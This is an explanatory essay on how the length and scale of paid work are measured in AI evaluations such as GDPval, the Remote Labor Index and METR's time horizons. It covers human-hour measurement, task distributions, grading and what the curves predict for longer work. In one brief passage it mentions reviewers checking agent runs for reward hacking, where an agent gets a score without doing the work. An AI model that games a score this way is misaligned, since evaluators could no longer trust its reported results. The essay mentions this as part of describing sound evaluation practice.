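# Task duration and project scale in evaluations of AI on real paid work

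## What does it mean that a piece of work takes a person ten hours?

Tests of AI systems on work that people do for pay have produced very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) had professionals compare AI work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations, and the best model won or tied 47.6% of the time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gave whole freelance projects to AI agents (models that have tools and work through many steps alone), and the best agent did as well as the freelancer on 2.5% of them. The freelance projects had also taken people longer, so length is an obvious possible explanation for the gap.

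Testing that suspicion requires a measure of length that works for both a legal memo and a 3D animation. The usual measure is the number of hours the work takes a person, but two people can give very different numbers for the same piece of work and both be right.

### Task, project and job

One project that Mazeika and colleagues collected is the redesign of a bathroom and the apartment around it. The client wants three designs for the bathroom and six furniture layouts for the apartment, and the designer picks one layout as final. For the final version, the client also wants a ceiling and lighting plan, a toilet installation plan, an electrical layout and a floor finish plan. The package also includes a clean digital tracing of the old official floor plan.

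Tracing the floor plan is a task: a bounded piece of work with one brief and one result. The project is everything the client commissioned and paid for, delivered as a whole. The job is the continuing role of interior designer, and much of it never appears in a project folder, such as finding the client in the first place or talking them out of a bad idea. (Freelance sites use "job" for a single commission, which is a project in the sense used here.)

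Suppose the tracing takes two hours and the whole commission, which includes it, takes forty. An evaluator who tests only the tracing has a two-hour piece of work, and one who tests the commission has a forty-hour piece. Neither Patwardhan and colleagues nor Mazeika and colleagues test AI on a whole job. Patwardhan and colleagues test it on tasks, at least 30 for each occupation. Mazeika and colleagues test it on projects, excluding open-ended contractor roles and work that needs a team or a conversation with the client.

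### Human hours and machine hours

Human completion time is the number of working hours a person needs to produce the deliverable, meaning the finished files that go to the client. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave the same financial modelling tasks to analysts and AI agents in *FrontierFinance*. On the ten tasks where human graders compared the results, the analysts averaged 18.3 hours, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.97 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.71. The agents also scored lower. The average task length is still 18.3 hours, because human completion time doesn't depend on how long an AI system runs.

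Readers can easily confuse the hours a person needs for a task with the hours an AI agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent evaluator METR, warns that a model's "time horizon" (roughly, the length of task that it completes half the time) refers to human hours, not to how long an agent can work on its own. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports a figure for agent running time instead. OpenAI counted 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each human workday, or 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight human hours, adding together the hours of agents that run at the same time. Nobody can convert that figure into human completion time without knowing what the agents produced, because an agent may finish in one hour what takes a person eighteen, or spend an hour on something a person does in a minute.

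Human completion time also excludes the time needed to check a model's work. For the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI released, Patwardhan and colleagues put the average time to do the work at 404 minutes. They separately measured an average of 109 minutes for an expert to review a model's attempt.

### Where the hours come from

The most direct way to measure how long a task takes people is to hire them, give them the brief and time them. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR did this with more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, the contractors worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others.

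Measured times can still be wrong. Kwa and colleagues compute durations only from successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks. The average therefore leaves out someone who would have needed twenty hours but gave up after six, and it comes out too short. The pay scheme made this worse, since a contractor could earn more by quitting early and moving on to a task that suited them better. Kwa and colleagues accept that their ratings for the longest tasks are probably underestimates. Times for short tasks err in the other direction, because contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit.

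A task's measured duration also depends on how several people's times are combined. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office software skills, twenty junior workers did the tasks. At least two people did each task, and a third did it when the first two times differed substantially. The result is the average of the two shortest valid times. This guards against a time inflated by a long break, but it drops the slowest time whenever there are three, so the result tends to be too low.

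Timing work is expensive, and many evaluators instead ask the professional who did it how long it took. Mazeika and colleagues took their hours from the freelancers who made the original deliverables. They used the midpoint when a freelancer gave a range, and they have no time for 16% of projects. Freelancers often rounded, so the figures bunch at whole numbers. Patwardhan and colleagues also relied on self-reports, but had several other people from the same occupation review each figure and correct errors. They still warn that experts may have reported too much or too little. Self-reported hours have the advantage of describing real work under ordinary conditions. Timed work can be more artificial. Krumdick and colleagues asked their analysts not to use the plug-ins they would normally rely on, and made them follow a grading rubric, which added hours.

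When nobody has recorded how long a task took, someone has to estimate it. Krumdick and colleagues report both an expert's estimates and the actual times, which is rare. A finance professional who helped design the tasks expected them to take 12.5 hours on average, but the analysts needed 18.3. Some individual estimates were further off, and they missed in both directions. The expert expected a three-statement model (a spreadsheet that links a company's income, balance sheet and cash flow) to take 13 to 16 hours, but the two that analysts built took 35 hours each. Two lender models, which test whether a company can repay its debts, took 6.5 and 7.5 hours against an estimate of 10 to 12, apparently because the analysts had just built a similar model and could reuse what they had learned.

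Time estimates for software tasks can also be inaccurate. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports that human annotators sorted by how long they thought each fix should take. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks from the "1 to 4 hours" group took between two and three hours, within the estimated range.

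Language models now do some of this estimating, because they can read thousands of task descriptions cheaply. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* uses Claude to estimate task times from real user conversations, but notes that the model lacks context about the user's expertise and workflow. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human estimates, on only 34 samples. A threefold error would turn ten hours into thirty, or into a little over three. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found systematic errors. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 fell in too narrow a range, so long and short tasks looked too similar. On a set of cybersecurity challenges, the same models ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently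 overestimated how long they take.

Liu and colleagues instead propose inferring human time from how AI models perform. They score each task's difficulty by which models solve it, and find that on METR's tasks this difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. On the cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of their predictions fell between half and double the recorded human time, although they counted only challenges that at least one model had solved. The method may be useful for forecasting, but it cannot show whether AI fails more often on longer work, because its estimates of length are already based on those failures.

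### Whose hours

Even when measured perfectly, the time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the people who maintain it with skilled contractors who had never seen it. One issue concerned a script that stopped with a file-not-found error. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both fixes were good enough to merge unchanged. Another issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. Across the issues that both groups attempted, the contractors needed roughly 5 to 18 times as long. They were competent programmers, but they had to learn the project's tools and how its code fitted together.

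So the same task can take an insider fifteen minutes and a newcomer two hours. The newcomer's time seems to be the better guide to AI performance. The AI models in this experiment succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and much less often than the maintainers' times would. They never fully completed the ten-file commenting task in about 30 runs, though a maintainer could do it quickly. This evidence is thin, covering a few issues and three models from 2024, but it fits METR's description of its own scale, in which a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor with little context could finish in two hours.

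Evaluations differ in whose hours they count. The experts behind GDPval built tasks from their own work and had 14 years of experience on average, so their times are probably closer to an insider's. A freelancer is usually new to the client but knows the craft and has their own templates and habits. Ten hours on one of these scales may be fifteen or fifty on another, and there is no general way to convert between them. Skill can also offset unfamiliarity with the work. Most of METR's contractors had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and an average engineer who was equally new to the code might well be slower.

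### The typical piece of work and the average one

Suppose a designer finishes five jobs that take 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 hours. The total is 100 hours, so the mean is 20, but four of the five jobs took 10 hours or less. The median, or middle value, is 5 hours.

Working times nearly always have a long upper tail, because a job cannot take less than zero hours but has no upper limit. The things that lengthen a job also tend to multiply the time, as when a client has twice as many rooms or a file format slows every step. Mazeika and colleagues find that their project times are roughly log-normal, meaning the logarithms of the hours roughly follow a bell curve. For an exact log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), where σ is the spread of the natural logarithms. Their mean of 28.9 hours and median of 11.5 give a σ of about 1.36, which would put about two thirds of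 projects between 3 and 45 hours.

A few very long tasks can raise the mean well above the median. In the full GDPval set, the mean is 8.63 hours, the median is 4, and the longest task takes 605. That one task adds almost half an hour to the mean of all 1,320 tasks. Comparing the mean of one evaluation with the median of another can therefore make two similar collections look very different. To combine several people's times on one task, Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values, which is less affected by very long times. For the designer's five jobs, it is about 7.5 hours.

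### Long because there is a lot of it, or long because each step needs the last

Labelling 500 photographs at 72 seconds each takes ten hours. Designing a small building and then its wiring might also take ten hours, but the parts of that work depend on each other. Ten people could label the photographs in an hour without speaking to each other, and a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the others. The wiring plan depends on where the walls are, so moving a wall makes even a carefully drawn plan wrong.

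METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Financial modeling is long in the same way. Krumdick and colleagues point out that one wrong cell reference can spread through thousands of linked cells, and that an error of one percentage point in the discount rate can change a company's estimated value by hundreds of millions of dollars.

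Most commissions mix work that can be split among several people with work whose parts depend on each other. In the bathroom project, the three bathroom designs are largely independent, so three designers could take one each. Within each design, the rendered views, the material sample board and the 3D file must all show the same bathroom. The electrical layout depends on the final furniture layout, and both depend on a tracing that is true to scale. METR deliberately keeps work that is long only because there is a lot of it out of its tasks. Mazeika and colleagues and Patwardhan and colleagues record total hours without separating the two kinds of work, so two ten-hour projects in their data may have little in common besides their length.

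## How large is the work in GDPval and in the Remote Labor Index?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both consist of real professional work, and each piece comes with a finished human version for comparison. Professionals wrote GDPval's tasks and chose their size within OpenAI's rules, while most projects in the Remote Labor Index are the size of a job that a client once paid for.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

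To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mainly on a computer. GPT-4o labeled every task in an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

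Professionals from those occupations then wrote the tasks, and OpenAI accepted about one in ten applicants. Each task pairs a request, often with reference files, with a deliverable based on the writer's own past work. The review process limited task size at both ends. An OpenAI model flagged submissions that looked too simple, such as five minutes of work, and reviewers from the same occupation checked that a colleague could do the task with the material provided. A request for a valuation memo would easily pass that check, but six months of advising a company on a merger would fail because much of what the adviser learns is never recorded in a file.

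GDPval's full set has 1,320 tasks, each of which went through at least three human reviews. Human experts have graded AI work on only 220 of them, five per occupation, so the headline scores come from this "gold subset". At least three quarters of the tasks in the subset require no more than one file as a deliverable, although one requires 36.

### How the Remote Labor Index came together

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, started with individual freelancers instead. They ruled out about a third of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and advertised in the rest for people willing to sell finished work. The 358 freelancers they recruited had logged an average of 2,341 hours and 89 jobs on the site. The freelancers received $15 to $200 per project for an old brief, the input files and the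 files they had delivered.

For the Remote Labor Index, researchers collected 550 projects. They discarded those with incomplete briefs, those that needed contact with another person and those whose files their grading software couldn't display, which left 240. Forty of these came from outside the ordinary Upwork categories. The researchers found 33 pieces of digital work online and got the creators' permission to use them, and they hired freelancers to supply seven more in unusual lines of work.

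The final projects cover 23 categories, and video, computer-aided design, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the most common. Some are small, such as two Halloween-themed Facebook ads with recipe photos and a coupon code, but the bathroom and apartment commission described earlier calls for more than 25 separate files. The longest project took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. Together the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991.

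The fees also suggest that an hour in one collection isn't the same as an hour in the other. An average project in the index cost $632.60 and took 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. GDPval's graded tasks work out to $42 an hour. The comparison is rough because OpenAI priced its tasks at US median wages, while the index mostly uses what freelancers earned in a worldwide market.

### What both leave out

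Neither collection contains work that requires talking to a client. For the index, Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories such as customer service, coaching, recruiting and project management, and instructed agents in the standard prompt not to ask questions. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people or depend on extensive unwritten know-how, personal data or proprietary software. In both, an AI system gets a written brief and has one chance to deliver the work.

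The hours that freelancers reported may include some of the time they would normally spend asking questions, showing a draft and making corrections on, for example, a forty-hour design commission. An agent gets no feedback on a draft, but it does get a brief that a professional has already made complete, which real clients rarely provide.

To test how much a complete brief matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Scores on both evaluations therefore probably overstate how well AI would do with a real client's first email.

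Other exclusions make the two evaluations differ further. The index has no desktop or mobile apps, because evaluators view everything in a web browser. It has no search engine optimization, because the results take months to appear, and little legal work, because of privacy. It also leaves out content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have given the researchers little information. GDPval kept such work, and Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks as things like writing, web search and administration. If the index had included writing, its first scores would almost certainly have been higher.

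### How far the hours overlap

The main text of the GDPval paper gives an average of 7 hours per task, which fits the 404 minutes reported for the 220 graded tasks. The appendix gives 9.49 hours for the same tasks. The lower figure uses the task writers' reports, and the higher one may average the estimates of several reviewers. By the appendix figures, the median graded task took 5 hours, and the middle half took between 2.4 and 10 hours. The longest took 100 hours, so the full set's 605-hour task is not among the graded tasks.

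For the Remote Labor Index, the log-normal curve described earlier, with a median of 11.5 hours and a σ of about 1.36, gives an estimate of how many projects exceed any given length. The natural logarithm of 40 (3.69) minus that of 11.5 (2.44), divided by 1.36, is 0.92, so a 40-hour project is 0.92 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. About 18% of projects should be longer than that. By the same method, about 64% took more than 7 hours and about 6% took more than 100.

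These shares are calculated from summary statistics, not counted from actual projects, but the longest project provides one check. The curve predicts that about one of the roughly 200 projects with a known time should take longer than 450 hours, and the longest took 450.

The table compares the graded GDPval tasks with the Remote Labor Index. All the index figures come from the calculation above, as do the GDPval figures for 7 and 40 hours, which are based on a log-normal curve fitted to GDPval's published quartiles.

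| Work that took a person more than | GDPval, graded tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 50% | 73% |
| 7 hours | about 38% | 64% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 54% |
| 40 hours | about 3% | 18% |
| 100 hours | none | 6% |

The two ranges overlap a good deal. On the same assumptions, a randomly chosen GDPval task would be longer than a randomly chosen index project about 31% of the time. The clearest difference is among the longest work. The index has perhaps 35 to 40 projects longer than a working week, compared with about half a dozen graded tasks in GDPval.

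Projects in the Remote Labor Index are similar in length to other freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues looked at 275 completed jobs from 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers and found a similar average length. Letting freelancers choose which past projects to sell to the index doesn't seem to have made its projects much longer than average, even though people may prefer to sell work they are proud of.

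### How the graders decide

In GDPval, a grader from the relevant occupation sees the request, the reference files and unlabelled deliverables, and ranks the deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each result, so a model's win-or-tie rate averages nine comparisons per task. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time.

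Evaluators for the index know which deliverable came from the freelancer and use it as the reference for what the client accepted. They decide whether the AI's version satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. If the freelancer's files have small flaws, evaluators allow similar flaws in the AI's files. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

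An evaluation in the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average, with a suggested maximum of 20. That is far less than graders spent on GDPval's shorter tasks, but evaluators could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, and at launch such flaws were often obvious.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement is easy when nearly everything fails, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more informative. They reviewed every AI deliverable that evaluators had accepted, and two of them regraded 50 randomly chosen comparisons without finding a wrongly rejected one. That puts the share of wrong rejections below 5.8% with 95% confidence. An error rate near that limit would have mattered a great deal when the best agent scored 2.5%,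 but it could not have reduced a score like GDPval's to that level.

Harsher grading in the index may not explain the gap between the two benchmarks' scores, because GDPval is harsher in one respect. An AI deliverable that is usable but slightly worse than the expert's still loses. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, so it lost about 61% of comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unusable, then about 18% of all its deliverables were. This is a rough calculation, and "usable" is a lower bar than the index sets, since evaluators there also compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. But judging GDPval by whether a client would accept the work could well raise its scores and widen the gap.

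### Scores at launch and since

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% at GDPval's launch in 2025. The win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen quickly by then, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. The best model has since won or tied against the human experts about 74% of the time.

Newer results mostly compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks and counted 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A turn is one round of the model acting and reading the result. On a later version of that test, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports an Elo score of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. Elo scores are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The scores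 don't measure how often either model would beat a professional.

OpenAI has also begun to test models on larger pieces of work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval built from long workflows in real consulting, finance and design projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

When the Remote Labor Index launched, the AI agent Manus had the highest automation rate, 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Each project adds about 0.4 percentage points, so the ranking means little.

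Less than eight months later, scores had risen well above that level. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives automation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects. Scale AI's public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also gives 15.8% for Fable 5, while The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. The ranking has no entry yet for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

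Part of the rise comes from better conditions for the agents. At launch, the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, and the researchers' computer-use agent stopped after an hour by default. In the new runs, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this loop improved results, but it has not separated the effect of the new set-up from that of the new models.

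People still do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four older models, but its scores for newer models were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from people, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. An AI judge that can't reliably use the software needed to inspect the work may miss serious flaws. For the bathroom commission, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed, as anyone who opened the file would notice.

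### Other collections of paid work

SWE-Lancer (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models only on real freelance software engineering jobs, worth $1 million in total, so the natural measure of a job's size is its price rather than its hours. FrontierFinance tasks have a measured average of 18.3 hours, between the averages of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. That figure is the share of a grading rubric that the models fulfilled, so it isn't comparable with an automation rate, which gives no credit for a partly correct project.

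### How much of the gap length can explain

In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Project length alone does not seem to explain the gap. About 36% of the index's projects took a person 7 hours or less. Even if GPT-5 failed every longer project and completed the shorter ones at only its GDPval rate, it would complete 14% of all the projects, or about 33, but it completed four. If it failed every project over two hours, it would still complete about nine. Length alone could account for the result only if GPT-5 failed every project longer than about an hour, yet half of the GDPval tasks behind its 39.0% win rate took experts at least five hours.

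The numbers are approximate, since the project lengths come from a fitted curve and a freelancer's hour may not equal an expert's, but neither problem is large enough to explain the mismatch. The assumption about shorter work is also cautious, because Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates in GDPval were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Length seems to matter within GDPval, but it can't by itself produce a gap this large. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found no fall in success as projects got longer.

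Apart from size, the most important difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably the kind of work. The index leaves out much of the writing that models did well in 2025 and has many projects in animation, 3D modeling and architecture, where an agent has to look at its own work and spot what is wrong. A GDPval task usually ends in one document or spreadsheet, while an index project may need a video, a 3D model and a set of drawings, and one bad file can make the whole delivery fail. GDPval's graders rated 89% of its requests as well specified, whereas the index's briefs stay close to what clients originally wrote. The graders also answer different questions in the two evaluations. A two-hour animation job in the index may therefore be harder for a model than a ten-hour memo in GDPval.

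## What do time horizons predict for longer paid work?

METR's time horizons offer a way to estimate how much AI success rates should fall between a 7-hour GDPval task and a 29-hour freelance project, if length makes paid work harder for AI. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to human completion time, which gives a predicted success rate for a task of any length. The curves are based on software and research tasks, so their predictions for other work, such as making a video or drawing a floor plan, can be checked only against results on that kind of work.

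### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues built the first version of the curve from 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script (a small program of typed commands) from four file names, take seconds. In a 56-minute task, the programmer writes a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to achieve a thirtyfold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

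Each task needs a human completion time and a record of the AI agent's results. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, files and a working loop. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR now uses six runs. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a continuous score, such as the speed of the trading program, and for those the researchers set the pass mark at human-level performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work.

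For each agent, Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 100%:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and ln is the natural logarithm. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly p drops as tasks get longer.

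The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 (four successes for every failure) and a 50% chance means odds of 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 1.39 at 80%, zero at 50% and −1.39 at 20%. Plotted as log-odds against the logarithm of time, the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line:

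log-odds = β × (ln h − ln t)

The slope is the change in the log-odds of success when human completion time grows tenfold. It equals −2.3 × β, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. With a slope of −2.3, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of one length succeeds about 9% of the time on tasks ten times as long.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies slopes between about −2.3 and −1.8. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to give an agent without review.

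GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. Paying for three attempts at a job therefore helps much less than a 50% success rate suggests, because on many jobs all three attempts will fail.

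### The prediction at 7, 29 and 100 hours

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours has log-odds of success of zero at 16 hours and 1.39 at 4 hours. These horizons are roughly the early-2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also gives 4 hours for the model's 80% horizon. A fourfold change in time is 0.602 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the slope is −1.39 / 0.602, or about −2.3 per tenfold increase in time. That makes β equal to 1, so the formula reduces to odds of success equal to 16 divided by the number of hours.

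A 7-hour task, about the average length in GDPval, has odds of success of 16/7, or 2.29, which is a 70% chance. A 29-hour project, about the average in the Remote Labor Index, has odds of 0.55, or a 36% chance. At 100 hours, the odds are 0.16, or a 14% chance.

The table shows how much these numbers depend on the inputs. One column uses the shallowest slope in the range Kwa and colleagues found. Another uses a 27-hour horizon, the longest that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

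| Human completion time | 16-hour horizon, slope −2.3 | 16-hour horizon, slope −1.8 | 27-hour horizon, slope −2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 70% | 66% | 79% |
| 29 hours | 36% | 39% | 48% |
| 100 hours | 14% | 19% | 21% |

The 36% applies to a project of average length, but most projects in the Remote Labor Index are shorter. Averaging the curve over the log-normal distribution of project times gives a predicted success rate of about 56% for the whole index. The same calculation gives about 72% for the graded GDPval tasks. If the curve held for both collections, a model's success rate would be about 16 percentage points lower on the index because its projects are longer.

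The best results so far are about 74% on GDPval and 15.8% on the index. The GDPval result is close to the prediction, but this may be a coincidence, since being judged equal to an expert by a grader is a different test from passing an automatic check. The index result is far below the prediction, and no plausible change to the slope would make the two agree.

### Whether the curve carries over

The prediction assumes that an hour of paid work is as hard for a model as an hour of METR's tasks, and METR doesn't claim this. Its researchers found similar exponential growth in other fields but different horizons, and they expect horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of about ten minutes in another kind of work. With the same slope, it would complete a 29-hour project about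 0.6% of the time.

METR's tasks are narrow even within computing. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that take people between one and a half and three and a half hours. Most tasks of that length are machine learning exercises or cybersecurity puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. OpenAI has said it targets these skills in its Codex coding models. Training on such puzzles could lengthen a model's measured horizon without making it better at a three-hour legal memo, though the post doesn't accuse companies of training for METR's chart.

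Instructions also differ between METR's tasks and paid work. METR's tasks have clear success criteria, and their instructions can be very long. One task, building a system that matches payments across currencies and time zones, takes people an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes and has a 3,000-word specification. A freelancer who quotes for 24 hours of work may get a few paragraphs.

Difficulty for AI may also not rise evenly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that it does. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

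This somewhat supports the prediction, because most paid projects take longer than 30 minutes, where the line is nearly straight. But a single line fitted to all task lengths includes the flat stretch, so it may understate how steeply success falls over the lengths of most paid projects. The shape beyond the longest tasks is a guess. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour, a 16-hour horizon would mean about 1% success at 100 hours instead of 14%.

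### How the measurements have moved

In the 2025 paper, time horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. They had doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues extended this trend and projected that a model would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which has a new system for running tasks and 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but growth since 2023 looked faster, with a doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. Estimates for the same individual models changed more. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of the difference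 to the new task list and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), who had since joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this guess already felt much too conservative. METR had by then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours.

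In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. Its November update uses new, harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, a 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, in the second half of 2027. That would be most of a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

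The update also includes work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much paid work depends on this sort of judgment, such as deciding which of six layouts to recommend, so a fast-growing horizon on checkable tasks may be a poor predictor of how well models do that work.

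### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR's 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a slope of −2.3, the predicted success rate on a 29-hour project is 15% at the low end of that interval and 69% at the high end.

The interval is wide because the model fails too few of the tasks. A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and estimating it requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry counts only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours, so the 100-hour prediction isn't based on any task close to that length.

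A few results can greatly change an estimated time horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of ten-hour tasks. A straight line in log-odds through those two points reaches 50% at about 26 hours. If the model instead succeeds on 70% of the ten-hour tasks, the line is flatter and reaches 50% at about 370 hours. That difference of ten percentage points is about three tasks out of 31, and it multiplies the horizon by 14.

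Similarly, one scoring choice moved the estimated 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, from 11.3 hours to more than 270. The higher estimate predicts that the model would finish most month-long projects, while the lower one predicts that it would fail most projects that take longer than a day and a half. When a curve is nearly flat and the data end well before it reaches 50%, the estimated horizon depends mostly on the choice of method.

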